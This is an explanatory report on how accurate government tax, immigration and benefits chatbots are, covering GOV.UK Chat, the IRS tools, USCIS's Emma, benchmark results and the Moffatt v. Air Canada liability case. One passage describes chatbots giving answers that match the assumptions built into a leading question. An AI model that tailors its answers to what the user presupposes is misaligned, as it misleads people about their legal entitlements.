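The auditors found that the IRS had never assessed whether its collections chat tools were accurate or effective, although officials had credited chatbots with reducing phone calls. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that it said would improve the service. Officials told the auditors that the IRS neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

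The IRS spent about $7.2 million on its chatbots and live chat over the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration tested the chatbots by clicking through the menus and typing in ordinary words, which IRS staff could have done at any time since 2021. It found broken links, insufficient responses and no Spanish search box. The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations and said it had fixed the links and responses and asked its vendor to add the search box.

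### Alaska's probate assistant

Courts face a similar problem with people who have no lawyer. Alaska's court system set out to build an AI assistant, AVA, to answer questions about probate, the legal process for settling a dead person's estate. Users may be recently bereaved and new to the courts, and an answer that invents or omits a step could delay the whole estate.

In *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, Perlo (2026) reported for NBC News that the project had lasted a year and that hallucinations and unexpected results had repeatedly delayed it. Limiting the chatbot to one area of law evidently did not stop it from making things up.

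The delay can count in the court system's favour. New York's chatbot also gave false answers, but New York kept it available to business owners while trying to fix it. Delaying a project takes staff time and leaves people without the tool for longer, but it avoids the risk that someone will lose an inheritance by relying on a false answer.

### Who found the errors

The people who found the errors in these tax chatbots were testing them, and their own taxes or benefits did not depend on the answers. Most were professionals who already knew the law or had time to look it up.

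| Chatbot | Error | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, Canada | Four of six questions not answered accurately | Office of the Auditor General of Canada | Asked two questions on each of three subjects |
| Generative tax chatbot, Canada | One plainly wrong response | Joseph Devaney, a tax expert | Held nine conversations |
| GOV.UK Chat | No capital gains tax on a house given to a sister | LITRG | Asked common tax questions |
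| GOV.UK Chat | A flat no on repaying the winter fuel payment, based on pension income alone | LITRG | Asked common tax questions |
| GOV.UK Chat | Missing conditions in an answer on rental income | Which? | Tried questions that readers often raise |
| Collections chatbot, IRS | 29 responses in need of improvement and 44 failed search terms | Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration | Followed 206 menu paths and typed in 53 terms |
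| AVA, Alaska | Hallucinations and unexpected results | Reported by Perlo | Emerged while the court system was building the tool |

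## Why do chatbots built on official sources still get the law wrong?

An official chatbot can give wrong answers because the guidance it draws on leaves out part of the law. Errors can also occur when the software searches for the right page, when it lacks a fact about the person asking, and when a language model writes the reply. A correct answer can become outdated if the law changes.

### Guidance that is simpler than the law

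Blank and Osofsky, in *Automated Agencies* (2023), use the word "simplexity" for explanations that make the law sound clear and simple without pointing out its complexity or reducing it. Making the law itself simpler requires changing it. In the invented heating grant, if the agency leaves the rule on tenancy agreements off its main page, the grant looks simpler, but tenants still have to satisfy the rule unless the legislature repeals it.

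Agencies have decent reasons for simplifying the law. The US Plain Writing Act requires federal agencies to write clearly and concisely for the public. In ten interviews that Blank and Osofsky held with federal officials in autumn 2021, one official said that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Another described tests in which users received an answer and then asked a question it had already covered. A reply that lists every exception is not much use to people who stop reading after two lines.

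The professors examined the Interactive Tax Assistant and Emma, a chatbot that US Citizenship and Immigration Services launched in December 2015. Emma matches a typed question to a topic, shows a prepared reply and opens a web page. By the agency's count, it had answered more than 35 million questions by 2020.

Some of Emma's simplifications were harmless or even useful. People who asked about fiancé visas read that the visa exists to speed up immigration. A federal appeals court has described its purpose more narrowly, as letting people enter the country temporarily while they wait for permanent visas, which can take months or years. Emma's answer was less precise, but most couples want to know when they can be together, and the visa does let them be together sooner.

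Other simplifications could change the result. The IRS tool said that the cost of artificial teeth is deductible, without conditions. Blank and Osofsky point to a provision that allows the deduction only if the work corrects a deformity caused by a congenital abnormality, an injury or a disfiguring disease. That provision is about cosmetic procedures, so it is more likely to affect someone who wants a better smile than someone replacing lost teeth. The tool's answer favours the taxpayer, but the IRS could disallow the deduction in an audit.

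During the pandemic, Emma's reply was too discouraging. It implied that permanent residents who stayed abroad for more than a year might lose their status, and the page it opened advised them to get a re-entry permit before leaving. Neither mentioned that border officers have discretion. A US Customs and Border Protection spokesman told a reporter that officers decided case by case and considered problems such as cancelled flights. Someone who had spent the pandemic in Canada could have read Emma's reply and never tried to return. The agency behind Emma could hardly promise leniency, but it could have said that officers would consider the circumstances.

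Officials found it hard to see answers like these as errors. One told the professors that the content could never be inaccurate because the agency had approved all of it, and that the tool's only possible mistake was to pick the wrong topic. But lawyers can approve a true sentence without noticing that it omits an exception some users need. The Government Digital Service is more realistic. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), it warns departments that the chatbot can only be as good as the content they publish.

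### The exception on another page

Even when the guidance is complete, the software has to find the relevant part. Semantic search looks for sections close in meaning to the question, but that closeness is a poor guide to whether a section affects the legal answer, because an exception often uses different vocabulary from the rule it limits. The heating grant's rule for tenants is on a page for landlords and refers to separate charges, so it could easily rank below several sections that repeat the income limit.

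Emma had a similar problem with its prepared replies. Blank and Osofsky imagined a permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative, and asked Emma whether permanent residents can leave the United States for that long. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status.

That is correct, but it leaves out the effect on citizenship. Applicants generally need five years of continuous residence, and an absence of between six months and a year breaks the period unless they can show otherwise. The carer's absence could therefore delay her citizenship even if she keeps her permanent residence.

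The agency had published this warning in two places. The carer could have reached the first by following a link about physical presence, getting a second reply that didn't mention the problem, and then reading the web page that opened beneath it. The second was on the page Emma had opened with its original answer, inside a tab labelled "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?" Someone planning to be away for eight months has no obvious reason to open that tab.

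A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system could miss the warning on the same page. If it keeps headings with each section, as GOV.UK Chat does, a heading about trips of over a year might make the warning rank lower for a question about an eight-month trip. An immigration lawyer would be less likely to miss it, because they would consider the client's plans as well as the words of the question.

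Retrieval may also explain why GOV.UK Chat told LITRG that giving a house to a sister doesn't trigger capital gains tax. People in Britain don't usually pay the tax on gifts to a husband or wife, and a search about gifts to close family could return that rule. This is a guess, since LITRG doesn't say which pages the answer cited.

### Facts the chatbot doesn't have

Many legal questions can't be answered without more facts from the person asking, who often doesn't know which facts matter. A decision tree collects those facts through questions, but the questions may be too crude. Blank and Osofsky tried the IRS tool with an imaginary car salesman who wants to take an MBA and become a manager. One question was whether he needed the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his or his employer's trade. He answered no, and after a few more questions the result was that he could deduct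 the cost.

The courts have been less certain. The professors cite two decisions that allowed deductions for an MBA and two that refused them. The tool didn't ask the salesman why he wanted the degree, and its answer didn't indicate that the IRS has fought other taxpayers over the same expense.

In another invented example, a student has a swimming scholarship. Her university expects her to compete and appear at fundraising events, so when the tool asks how much of the scholarship is payment for services, her parents choose "All". The tool then says the scholarship is taxable. But a 1977 IRS ruling treats an athletic scholarship as tax-free if the university wouldn't cancel it when the student is unable to take part.

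This example is less clear-cut than the professors suggest. The university's letter makes the scholarship conditional on meeting health requirements, so an injury might end it, and the tool's answer might then be right. The better criticism is that the tool never asked what would happen after an injury, so it would have given the same answer to parents whose daughter was certain to keep her scholarship.

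Letting people type freely doesn't solve the problem, because an ambiguous question leaves more for the model to fill in. The pensioner in LITRG's test mentioned only a pension, and the reply began as if there were no other income. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

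A chatbot can also make mistakes by applying facts from earlier messages to a new question. GOV.UK Chat uses earlier messages to interpret new ones, and *About GOV.UK Chat* says that clearing them before changing the subject will make the answers more accurate. Suppose a tenant asks about the heating grant for her mother, who owns a house, and then types "Can I get it too?" The chatbot might treat the tenant as a homeowner. Clearing the chat would prevent that mistake, but she would have to retype any details that still applied.

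### How the model writes the reply

A language model draws on its training text in every answer, and that text includes repealed rules, other countries' rules and confident advice from internet forums. Telling the model to use only official pages makes it less likely to draw on this material but doesn't remove it. If the search returns nothing about a particular condition, the model may fill the gap with something plausible, and the reader can't tell which sentences came from the official pages.

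The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, tested general-purpose models on questions about UK government services. Most answers were accurate, but a few were badly wrong. Some models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave such long replies that the useful part was hard to find. When the researchers made the models answer more briefly, accuracy fell. The institute suggests that models made to answer briefly don't prioritise GOV.UK over other sources.

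These were not official chatbots, so the results can't show how often training material appears in GOV.UK Chat's answers. But they do suggest that the short answers officials want may leave out important conditions. An editor who cuts a page to two sentences has to decide which conditions to drop, and a model asked for two sentences does the same thousands of times a day with nobody checking.

Chance also plays a part. A model usually picks each word from several likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. That would explain why New York's chatbot contradicted itself about housing vouchers.

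The wording of a question can also influence the answer, because language models tend to give answers that match what the question assumes. A tenant might ask, "I pay for heating through my rent, so I can claim, right?" Another with the same tenancy agreement might ask, "My landlord pays for the heating, so I can't claim, can I?" Both should get the same answer, but a chatbot could tell the first tenant that they can claim and the second that they can't. Neither LITRG nor Which? describes testing GOV.UK Chat with pairs of questions like these, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

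Putting the answer in the first line can also cause errors. People ask yes-or-no questions, and good writing for the web puts the answer at the top. But a model writes its reply from beginning to end. If it starts with "No", the conclusion comes before the conditions, and the rest of the reply can only qualify it. The pensioner who asked about the winter fuel payment got an answer like this. Some newer models work through a problem before they begin the visible reply, which should help.

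### When the law changes

Agencies handle sudden, well-publicised changes fairly well. When the US government postponed the tax deadline in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, the IRS tool gave the new date of 15 July. An official told Blank and Osofsky that changes like this are easier to handle than guidance that slowly goes out of date without a new statute to prompt a review.

The professors couldn't always establish who was responsible for noticing changes in the law. At some agencies, a central office supplied the same text to the chatbot, the website and perhaps the call centre, so a correction could reach all of them. At others, a separate team wrote the chatbot's answers and had to monitor the law on its own. Such a team can write text that suits the chatbot better, but a correction to the website won't automatically reach the chatbot.

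Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) removes some of the work of keeping a chatbot up to date. Once a department edits a page and the software processes the new version, the chatbot can use it in its next answer. But the old rule may remain on a forgotten page, and it will still be in the model's training data. Preferring the newest page isn't always right either, since someone filing a late tax return needs the rules for the year the return covers.

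*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) describes a case from Britain's Department for Business and Trade in which someone searches Google for the cost of setting up a charity. Google's AI summary says £40 by post or £13 online. The department's correction is that incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026.

The summary's figures look like old fees, though it isn't clear whether they came from an outdated page or from the model's training data. The correction is also incomplete, because many British charities are not companies and don't pay that fee. Anyone answering the question needs to know what kind of charity the person has in mind.

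### A £1,000 pay rise

The most widely reported complaint about GOV.UK Chat concerned Tax-Free Childcare, a British scheme worth up to £2,000 a year per child in most cases. When the chatbot launched, The Times published criticism of its answers by Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, says Neidle's examples covered childcare and capital gains tax. LITRG also found a false answer about capital gains tax.

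The fullest account of the childcare exchange is second-hand. According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, the chatbot was asked what would happen to someone's eligibility if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. It reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

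Parents cannot claim Tax-Free Childcare if they or their partner expect an adjusted net income "over £100,000" in the current tax year, according to the government's page on the scheme. The new income in the question is exactly £100,000, so the chatbot's conclusion was correct if that figure was the person's adjusted net income and their partner was also within the limit.

But most people who say they earn £99,000 mean their salary. Adjusted net income starts with all of a person's taxable income, including savings interest and rent. Some items, such as trading losses, are then deducted, according to the law firm Gateley's guide *Free childcare hours*. Payments into a personal pension also reduce it. Parents who give the chatbot the same figures can therefore be on different sides of the income limit.

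| What the parent expects this tax year | Adjusted net income | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A salary of £100,000 and no other income | £100,000 | Yes |
| A salary of £100,000 and £200 of savings interest | £100,200 | No |
| The same salary and interest, with £800 paid into a personal pension, which tax relief tops up to £1,000 | £99,200 | Yes |
| A salary of £99,000 that rises to £100,000 halfway through the tax year | £99,500 | Yes |
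| A salary of £100,000, with a partner whose adjusted net income is £110,000 | £100,000 | No, because of the partner |

The chatbot's answer would give the parent in the second row the wrong result because of £200 in interest. It would give the parent in the first row the right result, but could still harm them later. If they believe the scheme has no income limit, they have no reason to be careful about their next pay rise.

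That mistake would be expensive, because parents lose the whole benefit as soon as their income passes the limit, and the free nursery hours for working parents have the same limit. *Beat the £100,000 tax trap*, a guide from the investment platform AJ Bell, puts the combined value of the two benefits in September 2025 at almost £27,000 a year for a family with children aged nine months and two. Parents could keep the benefits by putting a small pay rise into a pension, but they probably wouldn't think of it if they had read that no limit applied.

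The department responsible rejected the criticism, telling National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). This is defensible if the reply meant only that an income of £100,000 is within the limit, but even then it left out the number the parent most needed. "You can still claim if your adjusted net income is £100,000 or less" would have been shorter and safer.

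GOV.UK Chat can explain a threshold properly. Its reply to Which? about the £12,570 income tax threshold was fussy, but it made the cutoff clear.

The published accounts don't show what went wrong with the childcare answer. The guidance doesn't seem to be the cause, since the official page gives the limit in a short list. The search may have missed that page, and the model then answered as if there were no limit because the text it received didn't mention one. Or the model may have had the page, compared the two numbers correctly and described the result badly. The government could find out by checking which sections the search returned.

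### What better models can fix

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in an early test to 90% before launch, according to Public Sector Network. The improvement can't be attributed to the model alone, because engineers were also working on the rest of the system. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the chatbot beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, which suggests that good sources and good search matter as well as the model.

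According to the same post, inaccurate answers often address only part of a question. Stronger models should reduce this kind of error, since they are better at combining information from several pages and at connecting an exception to the rule it limits. They should also make up less and be less easily swayed by leading questions. If the design allows it, they can search again when the first results look incomplete, or ask the user for a missing fact.

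The Open Data Institute's results are already a little old, because newer models are stronger than Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from late 2025. The rare, badly wrong answers the institute found may well be rarer now. Measuring any change would require large new tests, because a handful of questions will usually miss an error that occurs once in several hundred answers.

Even a better model can give wrong answers when a department hasn't updated its page, a parent hasn't mentioned savings interest, or the official guidance leaves out an exception. The model might have learned the exception from the statute during training, but an instruction to answer only from official guidance tells it not to use that knowledge. The instruction is still sensible because it also keeps out repealed rules and bad advice.

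## How is the accuracy of an official chatbot measured?

Measuring a chatbot's accuracy involves picking the questions, deciding what a correct answer must contain, marking the replies and deciding how to count refusals. Any of these choices can change the result by several percentage points. GOV.UK Chat is a good example because the Government Digital Service (GDS) has published a fair amount about how it arrived at its 90% figure.

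### Where the 90% comes from

GDS ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version of the chatbot 23,838 questions, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a trial version of the GOV.UK app. Staff checked only some of the answers. They scored 1,084 answers from the web pilot by hand and reviewed the answers to 1,338 app pilot questions that government guidance covered.

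If 1,338 randomly chosen answers are 90% accurate, the margin of error is under two percentage points, so chance is a minor problem. Who asked the questions and what they asked about matter more. The app pilot recruited people through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unreleased apps, so they all had Apple devices and were willing to test software. They may well phrase questions more clearly than someone who has just lost a job.

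A chatbot can also have high overall accuracy while doing poorly on one subject. Suppose a fifth of the questions are about tax, and the chatbot gets 70% of those right and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%. GDS gives one figure for all topics, and that figure could be correct even if LITRG was right that the tax answers were worse.

GDS judges the chatbot on six criteria. The table applies them to the invented heating grant.

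| Criterion | What GDS looks for | A reply that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The reply sticks to the GOV.UK content that the search found | It invents a half-rate grant for tenants |
| Relevance and answer rate | The reply addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains how to insulate a loft |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | It gives the income limit as £30,000 |
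| Factual completeness | The reply includes all the necessary details | It omits the rule on tenancy agreements |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It gives two tenants opposite answers to the same question |
| Reputational safety | The reply contains nothing inappropriate | It jokes about people who can't pay their bills |

Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The remaining 10% therefore includes incomplete answers as well as false statements, and GDS has not published the proportion of each.

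The chatbot's initial accuracy is less certain than the later 90% figure. GDS gives its earliest benchmark as 76%, but in November 2024 the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that users first tested the prototype in November 2023 and that its answers were accurate 80% of the time (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). The two numbers may come from different samples or standards. From either starting figure, the error rate has at least halved, provided that GDS did not relax its marking.

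### Experts and marking models

Subject experts and content designers mark some of GOV.UK Chat's answers, and a language model marks others. Software also monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for staff. GDS does not say how much of the 90% figure is based on expert marking and how much on automated marking.

GDS's *DSIT*, an official record of how the chatbot worked in October 2025, describes test questions paired with an "ideal answer", which a marking model can use to judge the chatbot's reply. It lists factual precision and factual recall among the marking model's measures. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that the reply includes.

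Suppose the ideal answer for the tenant contains four facts: the income limit, the requirement to pay for heating, the rule on tenancy agreements and the deadline. A reply that gives only the income limit and the deadline has a precision of 100%, because both claims are true, but a recall of 50%, because it omits two of the four facts. A test that measured only precision would give this reply full marks, even though the omissions could lead the tenant to lose the grant.

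Marking by software is cheap enough to repeat after every change to the system, which a panel of experts could not do. But its mistakes can inflate a chatbot's score. If a marking model passed 98% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, a chatbot that was right 85% of the time would score 89%. Experts can detect this by marking a sample of the same answers. Outsiders can't check the marking of GOV.UK Chat this way, because GDS has not published its ideal answers.

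Asking users whether they are satisfied with a chatbot is no substitute for checking whether its answers are accurate. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that just under 65% of users in the 2023 test were satisfied, although the chatbot's answers fell short of the accuracy that GOV.UK demands. In the later app pilot, 64% were satisfied. Satisfaction apparently stayed flat while accuracy rose, but GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot, too few to detect a modest change.

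### Counting the questions it didn't answer

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions, and its accuracy is given as 90%. The accuracy figure is presumably a share of the answers it gave, because it can't answer 90% of questions accurately if it answers only 88%. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The 90% figure is the right one for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, while 79% is closer for a department estimating how many phone calls the chatbot could replace.

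A chatbot can also become more accurate by answering fewer questions. If GOV.UK Chat declined half of the questions it now gets wrong and still answered the others, its accuracy would rise to about 95% and its answer rate would fall to about 84%. Most users would be better off, because no answer is usually safer than a wrong one. But a chatbot that declined every difficult question could also reach 95%, so an accuracy figure is of little use without the answer rate.

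Some researchers test refusals separately. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) scores public-service chatbots from 0 to 5 on ordinary questions and uses a second set of questions that they should decline. But the second set consists of off-topic and improper requests, which are easier to recognise than a legal question that needs a human adviser.

The figures also describe one version of the chatbot at one point in time. After the app's soft launch in March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported the same level of performance as in the pilot but gave no new percentage. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot "experimental".

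### A public test with 22,000 questions

The Open Data Institute's test of general-purpose models, CitizenQuery-UK, is easier to examine because the institute has released most of the questions and the marking software. According to *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and gave it to a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B. The model generated fictional people of various ages, incomes and regions, questions they might ask, and answers based only on the text of the page. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers based their style on forum posts, mostly from Reddit. This produced 22,066 questions with expected answers.

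Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice, which is under 1% of the total. Some odd answers got through, including one published example in which an employer is told that a tax refund takes three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details. The original guidance was probably that giving bank details makes the refund faster.

The researchers then put the questions to 11 models. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a standard formula, 2PR/(P + R), which ranges from 0 to 1. The incomplete heating-grant reply, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, would score 0.67.

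The table shows the results when the models received no example answers to imitate. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims in a reply beyond the number in the expected answer.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
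| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 | 0.4% |
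| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

The spread of scores is more informative than the ranking. ChatGPT 5.2's median score was almost perfect at 0.96, but its mean was only 0.81. A model would have roughly that median, mean and standard deviation if about one answer in six scored zero and the rest scored 0.96. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median but fewer or milder failures, so a benefits agency might reasonably prefer it.

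Refusals were so rare that the researchers had trouble measuring them. Their detector wrongly labelled about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal, and only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly higher than that. The detector also counted a reply as a refusal if it corrected a mistaken assumption without answering the question, though a good adviser should often do exactly that. Refusals didn't count towards the scores.

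The institute's finding that shorter answers were less accurate comes from a second run, in which the models had three example answers to imitate. Six models made fewer claims in that run, and five of those six scored lower, though mostly by a small amount. The examples may have changed the answers in ways other than length, so this is weak evidence that brevity itself causes errors.

The scores of the longest replies are also odd. If an expected answer of about 80 words contains ten facts, which is plausible, Claude 4.5 Haiku's reply would contain about 27 claims. The marking model would have to find about 21 of them supported by those ten facts to give a score of 0.87. Some claims could repeat a fact in different words, but the researchers' checks rarely found overlapping claims, so the marking model may have accepted plausible statements that were not in the expected answer. Those checks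 covered 100 outputs and otherwise found that the model agreed well with human markers. Llama 3.1 8B also marked its own answers and came third, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured them.

None of this measures the accuracy of a deployed service. The models answered from memory, while GOV.UK Chat searches official pages first. The test used single questions, so it can't detect errors that come from earlier messages. It took the same number of questions from every page, regardless of what people ask most. Its expected answers also go out of date whenever the guidance changes.

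The test is also limited because each question can be answered from a single page, and the researchers told the model that wrote the questions to ask only about definite information. The test is therefore likely to miss cases such as a tenant whose exception appears on the page for landlords. If the expected answer omits that exception, a reply that includes it could lose marks.

*CIVI* (2026) tests ten models that can search the web on 4,097 expert-checked questions about government in three mainly English-speaking federations. It records how often the models search and how often they cite official sources, which helps to explain their errors. But the questions are multiple-choice, so they do not test whether a model includes the right conditions in its answer, which is where many of GOV.UK Chat's known mistakes occurred.

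### When the same accuracy does different harm

A simple accuracy figure counts every wrong answer as one error, even though the consequences can be very different, as examples from the Open Data Institute show. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland, and she might waste an afternoon applying for it. GPT-OSS-20B's answer about Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, wrongly required the claimant to be the guardian of a child who has died. That error would put off nearly everyone entitled to the money.

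A harm-weighted error rate takes the consequences into account. For each kind of error, multiply its probability by the average loss it causes, then add up the results:

H = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here p is the probability of an error of that kind and L is the loss, so H is the expected loss per question. As an example, three invented chatbots each answer 1,000 questions. A minor error wastes £10 worth of someone's time, and a serious one costs them a £300 grant.

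| Chatbot | Accuracy | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total loss | Loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90 | 10 | £3,900 | £3.90 |
| B | 90% | 40 | 60 | £18,400 | £18.40 |
| C | 85% | 150 | 0 | £1,500 | £1.50 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B does almost five times as much harm. C is the least accurate and the least harmful.

A random test can miss rare errors that greatly affect this measure. Suppose chatbot A also gives one answer in 10,000 that leads to an unexpected tax bill of £20,000. That adds £2 to the loss per question, an increase of about half. Yet a random test of 1,338 answers, the number GDS reviewed in its app pilot, would contain no such error about seven times out of eight. Testers are more likely to find these errors if they write questions about topics where mistakes are expensive, such as house gifts, visa deadlines and benefit cut-offs. They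 would then have to weight the results by how often people ask such questions.

Losses are also hard to estimate. The average has to allow for people who check the answer and come to no harm. It should also include losses to people who never used the chatbot, such as a worker whose employer follows a wrong answer and takes a cut of the tips. A refusal to answer can cause a loss too, if only the time spent on a phone call. Losing £300 matters much more to a tenant on £18,000 a year than to most landlords, and nobody can put a sensible price on losing the right to live in a country.

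Public Sector Network's commentary points out that a 90% score doesn't show whether the errors affect trivial questions or someone's tax, benefits or visa. An agency could address this without false precision by sorting errors into minor, serious and severe, and publishing a rate for each.

### Is the chatbot better than a phone call?

According to the same commentary, Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told The Times before the launch that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, contrasts answers in seconds with long waits on hold. It cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, but gives no accuracy rate for the staff who answer them now.

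The consultancy's commentary objects that a chatbot's reply is not equivalent to a staff member's. Staff can ask for missing facts, look up the caller's details, admit uncertainty and refer the case to a specialist. An adviser with the right records might notice that the pensioner asking about the winter fuel payment also has a part-time job. GDS's own research gives this some support, since some people in the pilots wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information.

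Staff can do this, but they don't always. In Canada, auditors found that the tax agency's phone agents answered only 17% of test questions on individual taxes accurately, though agents did far better on questions about callers' own accounts. GOV.UK Chat can also ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Murray may well be right about general questions, where neither the chatbot nor the adviser has a file to look at. But the comparison makes little sense for questions about a person's own claim, because the chatbot can't see the claim.

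Without the chatbot, many people would search the website rather than phone. According to GDS's official record, users found the chatbot comparable to GOV.UK's own search and easier than browsing. That finding is about convenience and doesn't show which method led more people to the right answer.

In a fair test, researchers would ask the chatbot and helpline staff the same questions, let both ask for more facts, and have experts mark the transcripts without knowing which came from the chatbot. They would also follow up with callers whom staff transferred, to see whether they eventually got a correct answer.

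The government would need to be as open about its helplines as it has been about its chatbot. In October 2026 the MP Neil Coyle asked how it checks the advice that staff at G4S, a private contractor, give to callers about Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. The minister, Stephen Timms, replied that specialists and quality teams monitor the calls and that his department acts on any problems, but he did not say how often the advice was right (UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026)).

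## Do operators have to pay for what their chatbots say?

Private operators sometimes have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong answer. In 2026 a German court ordered a company to stop its chatbot from making false claims about the company's doctors, but awarded no damages. A Chinese court dismissed a claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. None of the defendants was a public body, and only part of the reasoning applies to public bodies.

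### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied on 17 November, but the airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. (The flight home was still a day away when Moffatt applied, though the tribunal didn't discuss this.)

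Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal wrong. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Rivers found a duty because Air Canada was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer.
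2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot, and an employee had admitted in an email that the chatbot's words were misleading.
3. The defendant made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had looked into the fares before booking and then sought the refund in the way the chatbot described.
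5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied.

The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the Moffatt decision. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision gives so little information about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had taken reasonable care even though the answer was wrong, but it gave the tribunal no evidence about the chatbot. The tribunal also spent only one sentence on the duty of care. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care* describes Moffatt as apparently the only authority directly on that point.

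### The airline's two defences

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Press reports often attribute the separate-entity argument directly to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of wording that looks more like a standard contract clause. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its domestic flights, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

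The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human agent, since employers are ordinarily responsible for their staff. Rivers replied that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The principle was not new. Sookman cites a 1972 decision in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), California passed a law in 2025 that rules out a version of the defence by stopping defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

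The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information by clicking the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply, which linked to a page with the real policy. This is a better argument, because a cautious traveller might well have opened the link. But the reply seemed complete, so Moffatt had no particular reason to check it. Rivers said that Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

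### C$650.88

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price Moffatt had paid for the tickets and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The award seems to be C$20 too low. The fares and taxes itemised in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 for the tickets Moffatt bought and C$969.48 at the reduced rate, a difference of C$670.88. The tribunal made a C$10 error in each total, both in the airline's favour.

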